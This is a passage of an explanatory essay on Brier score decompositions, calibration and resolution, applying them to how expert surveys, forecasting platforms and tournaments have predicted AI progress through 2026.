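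Comparing the Brier scores of people who answered different questions can be misleading, because the scores depend partly on outcome variance. Yates gives the example of two doctors who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. The first has a much better score, 0.13 against 0.23, but 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease and 45% of the second's, which makes the outcome variances 0.09 and about 0.25. The first doctor did worse than someone who always answered 10%, and the second did slightly better than someone who always answered 45%. Subtracting the outcome variance helps, but MacKay doubts that any adjustment makes scores on different sets of events fully comparable. The same problem would arise with the 2023 survey, whose respondents saw different tasks.

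### Recalibration

Recalibrating A means replacing her 90% with 70% and her 10% with 30%, the frequencies in her record. Her forecasts then match B's, and her score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the calibration error always equals the amount by which this replacement lowers a forecaster's score. Resolution is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts, which is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04 for both A and B.

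Recalibration leaves resolution unchanged, as Zhu and Ebert note in their guide to checking weather forecasts, so it does nothing for C.

Forecasts with terrible calibration can still be useful if their resolution is high. Yates describes two market analysts who only ever give a 20% or 70% chance that prices will rise. When the first says 20%, prices rise 20% of the time, and when he says 70%, they rise 70% of the time. When the second says 20%, prices always rise, and when he says 70%, they never do. The second analyst has terrible calibration but perfect resolution, and Yates would hire him. An investor who knows his record can read his 20% as "certain" and his 70% as "impossible".

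For this reason Yates thought that psychologists paid too much attention to calibration. He cites Frederick Sanders, who found that in weather forecasting calibration error made up only a small part of the score, and that forecasts four days ahead were worse than those one day ahead mainly because they had less resolution.

Recalibrating A's forecasts assumes that her past record is a good guide to her future one. The score of 0.21 for her recalibrated forecasts comes from the same 20 milestones as the correction, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that such figures are too optimistic about what recalibration would achieve. On her next 20 milestones, the share of 90% forecasts that come true might be 60% or 80%. That share will also shift if AI progress speeds up or slows down between the two sets.

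### Yates's split

Murphy's calibration error measures how far off a forecaster's numbers are, but not in what way. Forecaster D sorts the milestones as A and B do, but writes 50% for the likely ones and 10% for the unlikely ones, both 20 points too low. His calibration error of 0.04 and Brier score of 0.25 are the same as A's, although A's numbers are too extreme and D's are too pessimistic about AI progress.

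Yates's covariance decomposition separates the two faults. It starts from a standard fact: the average of a squared gap equals the variance of the gap plus the square of the average gap. Expanding the variance gives

$$BS=\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathrm{Var}(f)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,d)+(\bar f-\bar d)^2$$

where a bar means an average over all the forecasts. The last term is the square of the bias, the average stated probability minus the proportion of events that happened. The first term is the same outcome variance as in Murphy's split.

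Yates rewrote the other two terms with two more quantities. The slope is the average forecast for the events that happened minus the average forecast for those that didn't. It would be 1 for a clairvoyant and 0 for C. Scatter is the variance that remains among the forecasts for events that turned out the same way, such as A's mixture of 90% and 10% for milestones that all arrived. The covariance equals the slope times the outcome variance, and the variance of the forecasts equals the scatter plus the squared slope times the outcome variance. With these substitutions, the formula shrinks to

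$$BS=\mathrm{Var}(d)\,(1-\text{slope})^2+\text{scatter}+\text{bias}^2$$

| Forecaster | Bias | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.32 | 0.134 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.21 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.25 |

D is easy to identify from the bias. Each of his forecasts is 20 points lower than B's, so adding 20 points back gives B's forecasts.

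The slope is harder to interpret. A's slope is twice B's, although they know the same things, because her forecasts are twice as far apart. This also makes her scatter four times as large. Slope and scatter both depend on what forecasters know and how widely they spread their forecasts, so a steeper slope alone doesn't show better knowledge. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is a safer guide in this example, since it is 0.4 for A, B and D.

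Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, regroups the formula into three terms that can't be negative. They measure the bias, how far the correlation between forecasts and outcomes falls below 1, and the mismatch between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes. A perfect forecaster has zero on all three. For imperfect forecasters, the mismatch term can mislead. A's is 0.01 and B's is 0.09, so A looks better despite being overconfident. B's narrower spread is right for someone who can tell only a little about which milestones will arrive.

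Changing what counts as "the event" can also change the bias. A's bias is zero because her 90% forecasts are too high and her 10% forecasts are too low by the same amount. If each forecast instead counts as a claim that her own call is right, she is 90% sure of all 20 calls and right on 14 of them, or 70%, so her bias is +0.20. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) used this second method to score quiz questions, where people chose an answer and stated how sure they were of it, so a positive bias there means overconfidence. In forecasts of whether milestones will arrive, a negative bias means that the forecaster expected too little progress, and he may have been overconfident, underconfident or neither.

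Yates tried out his method on 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities, who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of the games, so a person who always gave it a 65% chance would have scored 0.2275. Only nine people beat that. On average, the 38 participants rated the home team's chances 14 percentage points too low, and their average slope was just 0.07.

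The best forecaster scored 0.176 because his slope was 0.28, even though his answers were widely scattered. A forecaster in the middle of the ranking hardly distinguished between the games (slope 0.03), but this did little harm to his score because he mostly gave moderate probabilities. The worst forecaster scored 0.369, with a slightly negative slope and a lot of scatter. The total scores alone don't show that the middle forecaster was more cautious than knowledgeable.

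### What A believes and what she writes

Neither split shows whether A felt 90% sure or writes 90% whenever she means "likely", because every term in both formulas is the same either way. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to write what she believes, but only if she expects someone to score her, understands the rule and cares about the result.

The same doubt applies to C. His resolution is zero, but he might know as much as B and write 50% for everything he isn't certain about. Resolution measures only the knowledge that forecasters express by writing different numbers. A researcher who privately gives one milestone 60% and another 95%, but writes 80% for both, loses that distinction. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) counts this loss separately from calibration error and notes that recalibration can't reduce it.

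The basketball forecasts show signs of this habit. The less people felt they knew about the two teams, the closer their answers were to 50%. But how much they thought they knew was almost unrelated to how well they scored, so it was a poor reason to move toward 50%. Yates concluded that 50% is ambiguous because it can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the forecaster has hardly any. He suggested also asking people how secure they feel, though he admitted that, given his data, their replies were unlikely to predict accuracy. His subjects were amateurs, and he thought professional forecasters might do better.

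He also warned that a large bias can come from not knowing how often such events happen, or from a habit of giving high or low answers to any question. D may truly expect slow progress, or he may give low numbers to everything.

### Noise that looks like overconfidence

People also accidentally write numbers that differ from their beliefs. They hesitate between 60% and 80%, misread a question or answer differently at different times. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that such random error could explain why one line of research found people underconfident and another, which analysed its data in the opposite direction, found them overconfident.

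Suppose a forecaster correctly judges the probabilities of 3,000 events, of which 1,000 have a 10% chance, 1,000 have a 50% chance and 1,000 have a 90% chance. She usually writes down the probability she believes, but for one event in five she mistakenly writes one of the other two numbers, each equally often.

Her beliefs match the true chances exactly, but she looks overconfident when events are grouped by her answers and underconfident when they are grouped by their true chances. Her 1,000 answers of 90% include 800 events with a true chance of 90%, 100 with 50% and 100 with 10%. About 720 + 50 + 10 = 780 of these events happen, so events she rated at 90% happen only 78% of the time. For the 1,000 events with a true chance of 90%, her average answer is (800 × 90% + 100 × 50% + 100 × 10%)/1,000 = 78%.

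Murphy's split uses the numbers she wrote down, so it detects the overconfidence. But her slips raise her Brier score from 0.143 to 0.207, and only 0.010 of that 0.064 increase is calibration error. The other 0.054 is lost resolution, which an analyst would naturally mistake for lack of knowledge.

Not all overconfidence is necessarily noise. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues, and a forecaster like A, who never slips, would still be overconfident. A survey could measure the noise by asking the same people some questions twice, a few days apart. If their answers differ a lot although nothing has happened in between, the noise is large. The answers of the 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 can't be used for this test, because three years of news may have changed their forecasts.

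### Too few forecasts

The calibration error and the resolution are both too large, on average, when they are calculated from small groups of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to ten milestones, chance can still move the observed frequency away from 70%, as it did for the rainy days. The squared gap, which is the forecaster's calibration error, will average 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021, half the size of A's. With 100 milestones it would average 0.002.

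Resolution grows in the same way. If someone randomly sorts 20 milestones that each have a 50% chance into two groups of ten, their resolution will average about 0.013. If they spread the milestones at random over ten answers, two to each, it will average 0.11, nearly three times what A and B achieved. The Brier score isn't affected, because the false calibration error and the false resolution almost cancel, and a small shortfall in the outcome variance makes up the rest.

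Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction. They calculate *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1) for each group, where *o* is the frequency of the event and *n* the number of forecasts in that group. They average this over the groups, weighted by size, and subtract the average from both the calibration error and the resolution. They then add *ō*(1 − *ō*)/(*N* − 1) to both the resolution and the outcome variance, where *ō* and *N* are the same quantities for all forecasts together, so the total Brier score doesn't change.

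For the 20 milestones, the amount to subtract is 0.21/9 = 0.023. This lowers A's calibration error from 0.040 to 0.017 and B's from 0 to −0.023. The resolution they share falls from 0.040 to 0.030. A squared distance can't be negative, but the negative figure means that B's numbers match the frequencies more closely than luck would normally allow even a perfect forecaster. The gap of 0.040 between A's and B's calibration errors stays the same because they sorted the milestones into the same groups. Comparing people who sorted the same questions into the same groups is therefore safer than reading either person's figure alone.

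Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on artificial forecasts whose true calibration error and resolution he knew. He ran 100 trials, each with 250 forecasts spread over six answers. The uncorrected method overstated both quantities by about a tenth. The corrected method came much closer on average, though individual trials still varied a lot. The overstatement is therefore modest at roughly 40 forecasts per answer but serious at ten or fewer.

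The small number of milestones also limits what anyone can conclude about A. If her 90% and 10% forecasts were right and the milestones were independent, she would make 14 or fewer correct calls out of 20 only about 1% of the time. Someone who sorted the milestones at random would put seven or more of the ten arrivals in the "likely" group about 9% of the time. So the evidence that A's probabilities are too extreme is stronger than the evidence that she knows anything. AI milestones tend to come early or late together, so real data would support both conclusions less strongly than these percentages suggest.

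Comparisons between groups of people need the same care. Yates and colleagues compared students in China, Japan and the United States. The Japanese students had answered 75 questions, but the comparison of the other two groups used 29. Another researcher had noticed that calibration error and resolution both fall as people answer more questions, so the team drew two samples of 29 questions from the Japanese set and averaged the results. Otherwise, the Japanese students would have seemed better calibrated and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones just because they had answered more questions.

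### Choosing the categories

Murphy's split needs groups of forecasts that share an answer. When people write 62%, 65% and 71%, the analyst has to decide which answers belong together, and that choice affects the split. Suppose A had varied her answers slightly around 90% and 10%, so that no two were alike. If each answer forms its own group, every group has a frequency of 0 or 1, so the resolution is a perfect 0.25 and the calibration error is also about 0.25. If all 20 answers form a single group, the average forecast and the frequency are both 50%, so the resolution and the calibration error are both 0. Her score is about 0.25 with either grouping.

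Putting B's answers in a single group also makes the parts add up to 0.25 instead of his score of 0.21, because the calculation replaces his answers with their average. Siegert avoids this by defining the parts as differences between scores, so that they always add up to the score itself.

Finer categories also need more data. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of forecasts needed to estimate calibration error grows in proportion to the number of categories with the ordinary method, or to the square root of that number with a method that corrects for small groups. Going from five categories to 20 takes four times as many forecasts with the ordinary method and twice as many with the correction.

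Newer methods use the data to group forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes one called CORP, which assumes only that events given higher probabilities shouldn't happen less often. It sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequencies break this assumption. If 50% of the events given a 60% probability happen, but only 40% of those given 70%, CORP merges the two groups. Analysts therefore can't adjust the groups to get a better-looking result. However, CORP forms the groups using the same outcomes it then uses to judge the forecasts, and *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that its results can also be optimistic when there are few forecasts.

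## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Several groups' AI forecasts have since been checked, but only one of these records comes from the conference surveys. The others come from users of a forecasting website, tournament participants, newsletter readers and the LEAP panel, so most of the evidence about how well "AI experts" forecast is about other groups.

### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

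Levermore (2023) scored forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, using the median answers of the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. For each milestone, he checked whether a laboratory had publicly reached it by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he treated these results as showing what was feasible five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the milestones had been reached and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

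The median forecast in Grace's survey of 352 researchers got a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore moved every date later by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26, and when he moved every date sooner by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. He concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

Levermore's table of milestones supports a less favorable reading. He sorted the forecasts into three groups by rounding each one down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, or up to 10% if it was below that.

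| Stated chance after rounding | Milestones | Reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A forecaster who expected 30% of the milestones to arrive, but couldn't tell which, would have given each a 30% chance and received a Brier score of 0.215. The researchers scored 0.213, only slightly better, since lower is better. In Murphy's decomposition, their resolution was 0.021 and their calibration error was 0.018, so miscalibration cancelled most of what they gained by telling likelier milestones from less likely ones. Nearly three quarters of that resolution came from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker, the only one in the 90% group.

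Levermore also tested whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first. He randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the real forecasts' 0.21. But he shuffled them only once, and his result was worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers could tell the early milestones from the late ones.

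He worried that his rounding was unfair to the experts. A milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six went into the 10% group, although its chance at five and a half years was clearly over 40%. Drawing a straight line between the stated points removes this problem but doesn't improve the score, which is 0.22. With this method, moving the dates later gives 0.23 and moving them sooner gives 0.25. The original dates still score best, but the margin is too small to mean much with 32 milestones.

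Judgement calls about which milestones had been reached affect the score more. Levermore's 90% interval for the number reached ran from 7 to 15. He counted six milestones in the 10% group as reached. The score would have been 0.14 if three of those six had not been reached, and 0.34 if five more from the group had been. For example, he decided, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks and pass a plagiarism detector. Reversing that one decision raises the score to 0.24.

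Levermore describes progress as faster than expected in text and coding, and slower than expected in games and robotics. The six milestones met in the 10% group were mostly about language and code, such as writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The four missed in the 50% group were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. These two errors cancelled out, so the total of ten milestones met looks accurate against the expected nine.

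Researchers in the later surveys didn't forecast earlier dates for such tasks. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 of the forecast dates had moved later since 2016. They kept every old task in the questionnaire, including any they thought AI had already done. Their method can't show that AI has already done a task, because the gamma curve starts on the day of the survey and so always puts the 50% date in the future. The curve may therefore partly explain a late date for an old milestone, but it can't explain dates that moved further away.

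### Errors that cancel out

A larger record comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI for the platform, with prizes for good forecasts. The forecasts covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

Most of these questions asked for a number, such as a benchmark score, instead of a yes or no. Forecasters gave a probability distribution, and calibration is measured by where the true value fell in it. For well-calibrated forecasters, over many questions, a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on.

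Metaculus users' forecasts passed this test across all 69 questions together, with no sign of bias, but not when the questions were separated by subject. The users had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of machine-learning papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

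The Open Philanthropy analysis gives some reasons to doubt that these results show AI improving surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Several of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or very soon after.

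Metaculus forecasts on numerical questions about AI were, on average, only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole allowed range. Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score in which an even spread earns zero and higher is better. The AI questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the AI forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts on questions that closed two years before their answers arrived scored no worse than those on questions that closed within a year. Questions with more forecasters didn't score better, though every question had at least 25.

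The ranges were also too narrow on the low side, a sign of overconfidence. When the forecasters were too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their distribution than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, the true value would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

A mixed group of top forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. They did much better, averaging 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, there was weak evidence of the opposite fault, probabilities too close to 50%, but with so few questions, good calibration fits the data about as well.

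### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters forecast answers to the same questions between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

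Four of the results concerned what AI systems can do. Three were results on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

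| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question about it. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

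The climate questions help to explain the tie. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which led to smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology.

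The experts' lead on the AI questions may not mean they understood AI better. People who work on a technology may expect more of it, and AI happened to be the field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It seems to have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule. Members of the public did far worse than the participants, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median.

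### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it forecast benchmark results more accurately. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had heard of the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 for the researchers in the 2023 survey.

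| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
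| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. Four of the five results were above their median forecasts. Even if every median were perfect and the benchmarks were independent, at least four results would be above their medians about one time in five.

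The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this was already higher than the median earlier respondent had predicted for the end of 2025. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, 275 answered after the o3 announcement (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*), so the 40% median mostly reflects people who knew that score.

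Some of the largest errors came partly from outdated data in the survey. It listed 35% as the best result on Cybench, although a US government institute had measured 45%. Its revenue baseline relied on an August estimate for OpenAI, and Epoch AI calculates that the true baseline was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected baseline. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so a better baseline would have removed only part of the error.

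The survey also asked how likely it was that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its system during the year, and the organisers cancelled that question.

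In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare even the weapons question ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it measured the risk. That would have left the question unscored, but the organisers later counted it as a yes. Because there were only three probabilities, that decision moved the average score from 0.14 to 0.26.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project remarks that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on course for HLMI in 2030, but the two groups' similar accuracy weakens that inference.

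### Early results from the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is too new to score fully, and many of its first questions concern the end of 2026. Some of its forecasts have already proved wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

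The experts' apparent error of four or five years amounts to three problems on a small test, as a reader noted in a comment on the report. The test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. When the panel answered, the best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The set of problems also changes over time.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had passed the public's forecast and was most of the way to the other two more than seven months before the deadline.

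LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Bazir, the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, but it does fit the run of forecast events that happened years before most people expected.

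### Six milestones from the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey is too recent to score properly, but some of its milestones can already be checked. The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. For three of the milestones, Grace and colleagues report only an upper limit in their text.

| Milestone | 50% date | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Feasible, almost certainly |
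| Find and patch a flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 or earlier | Feasible, almost certainly |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2033 or earlier | Feasible, almost certainly |
| Do a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2042 | Arguable |
| Routinely invent and prove theorems for top journals | 2045 | Arguable |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Yes |

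The researchers expected the last task to take 27 years, longer than any other on the list. The full wording asks for a system that, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, can "solve one without more input from humans". Whether the Riemann hypothesis counts depends on how much human input is allowed. Alpöge guided the approach, though he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. A strict judge could say that Alpöge and Claude solved the problem together.

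Other results fit the wording better. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which is very close to giving it a list. In December the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that an internal Anthropic model had found the argument that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. On almost any reading of the milestone, at least one of these results meets it, so it arrived about 24 years before its 50% date.

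The theorem milestone is harder to judge because it requires the machine to choose what to prove, and to do so "routinely and autonomously". People drew up OpenAI's 4,000 problems, and most of the attempts didn't produce a solution. One judge could say that a system producing hundreds of results has plainly met the standard, while another could object that choosing a good question is half of a mathematician's job.

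The Putnam competition is an annual mathematics exam for university students in North America. In 2016, among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of matching the exam's best entrants by 2051. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by late 2026 they were answering questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer. The survey asks only what a leading laboratory *could* do within a year, so the milestone can be met even if no AI system has entered the Putnam.

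Scoring the security-flaw milestone also depends on the word "feasible". The Next Web reported in October 2026 that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind an estimated 70% of websites, through audits with OpenAI and Google models. People ran those audits, and PHP's developers released the repairs, whereas the milestone requires a machine to do both the audit and the repair after a one-sentence instruction. The PHP case therefore doesn't meet the milestone, but it leaves little doubt that a well-funded laboratory could have done so within a year. The same is true of the payment-website milestone, since 404 Media described mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that same month.

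Evidence on whether AI can do machine-learning research is mixed. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. That sounds like work fit for a conference paper. But when Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work that November, none met the standard it expects of employees. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

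A score for these milestones would therefore depend on the judge as well as on the forecasters. The word "feasible" makes it almost impossible to prove that a milestone was not met, since a laboratory may have been able to do something it never tried or never announced. Levermore acknowledges that his count is probably too low for this reason. The phrase "without more input from humans" makes it hard to prove that a milestone was met, because a strict judge can nearly always find a person who chose the problem, checked the answer or picked the best attempt.

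### Forecasts that are right or wrong together

Even with perfect judges, the 32 milestones aren't independent tests, because better chips, more money and better training methods speed up progress on many tasks at once.

Statisticians measure such a link between two outcomes with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go the same way. If every pair of *n* equally likely milestones has the same correlation, the share that arrives varies as much by chance as it would for a smaller number of independent milestones:

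$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between milestones is 0.2, 32 milestones provide about as much evidence as 4.4 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to only 5.0, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The true correlation is unknown, and 0.2 is only an illustration, but even a modest correlation means that a long list provides much less evidence than the same number of independent milestones would.

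The tournament's AI questions show how correlation between questions affects the evidence about calibration. If the published percentages are the chances each group gave to results at least as good as the real ones, each percentage for a perfectly calibrated group is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Such a group would average 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand times if the four questions were independent and about once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the corresponding chances are 4% and 25%.

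The same few language models set the records on all the benchmarks, so the superforecasters' misses are only partly independent. The four results aren't enough to show whether the superforecasters were poorly calibrated or had a single piece of bad luck. More benchmarks from the same years would add little, but forecasts from other periods would help, especially those from a period when progress was slower than expected.

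There are also too few forecasts at each probability to draw a useful calibration curve from any of these records alone. Levermore's record has one forecast at 90% and seven at 50%, and the 2025 survey has three resolved probabilities. The survey's benchmark results test only the medians, so a forecaster whose ranges were far too narrow could have done just as well.

The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page grades the forecasts that this annual review makes for the following year. Of 59 predictions in the 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 were right, 8 were partly right and 20 were wrong. This 53% success rate can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because they gave no probabilities. The report says 50% is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions concern unusual events. By that standard 53% may be quite good, but forecasters who pick their own questions can raise or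 lower their success rate by choosing easier or harder ones.

### Questions that resolve early

The questions settled so far aren't a fair sample, because a forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2050 can be proved too late at any time before then but can't be proved too early until 2050 has passed.

Suppose researchers correctly judge that each of 100 milestones has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, about 19 will arrive in the first three years. A reporter who lists only those 19, leaving out the 81 that haven't arrived, will find that every one came at least seven years before its forecast date, even though the researchers made no mistake.

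The check of the 2023 survey has this flaw, because people look up milestones when they hear that AI has reached them. None of the six milestones checked is a physical task. The survey's forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new home, for example, was a 50% chance by 2040, and AI's failure to do it by 2026 is almost no evidence against that forecast. On the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, a milestone with a 50% chance of arriving within 27 years has a 7% chance of arriving within three. The solution of a long-unsolved problem by 2026 was a surprise, but a calibrated forecaster should sometimes see surprises of that size.

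The tournament's Olympiad question has the same problem. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, and the question resolved by 2025 because AI had won it. If AI had not won, the question would still be open, and the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave an early win wouldn't appear among their errors. The benchmark questions are less prone to this problem if they asked for a score on a fixed date, since they would have resolved whatever AI scored.

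A fair test fixes the date first and then counts both successes and failures. Levermore did this, but the summer of 2026, ten years after the 2016 survey, is a better date for the test. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates, the median 50% date fell within ten years for 28 of the 32 milestones, and at exactly ten years for 15 of those. Scoring the milestones at ten years would therefore test far more forecasts of 50% or higher than the eight that Levermore had.

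Scoring the ten-year forecasts from 2016 would also test the other half of the respondents, whom Levermore had to leave out because their first date was ten years away. The two halves gave different answers for the same year. Respondents with fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song within ten years, and those with fixed years gave 27.5%. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.53 if the song counts as feasible by 2026, and 0.25 and 0.08 if it doesn't. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which way of asking produces more accurate forecasts, and the 2016 answers could now provide the first evidence.

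## Forecasts that cannot yet be scored: distant timelines and extinction risk

The most quoted AI forecasts cannot be scored yet. The median respondent to the 2023 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

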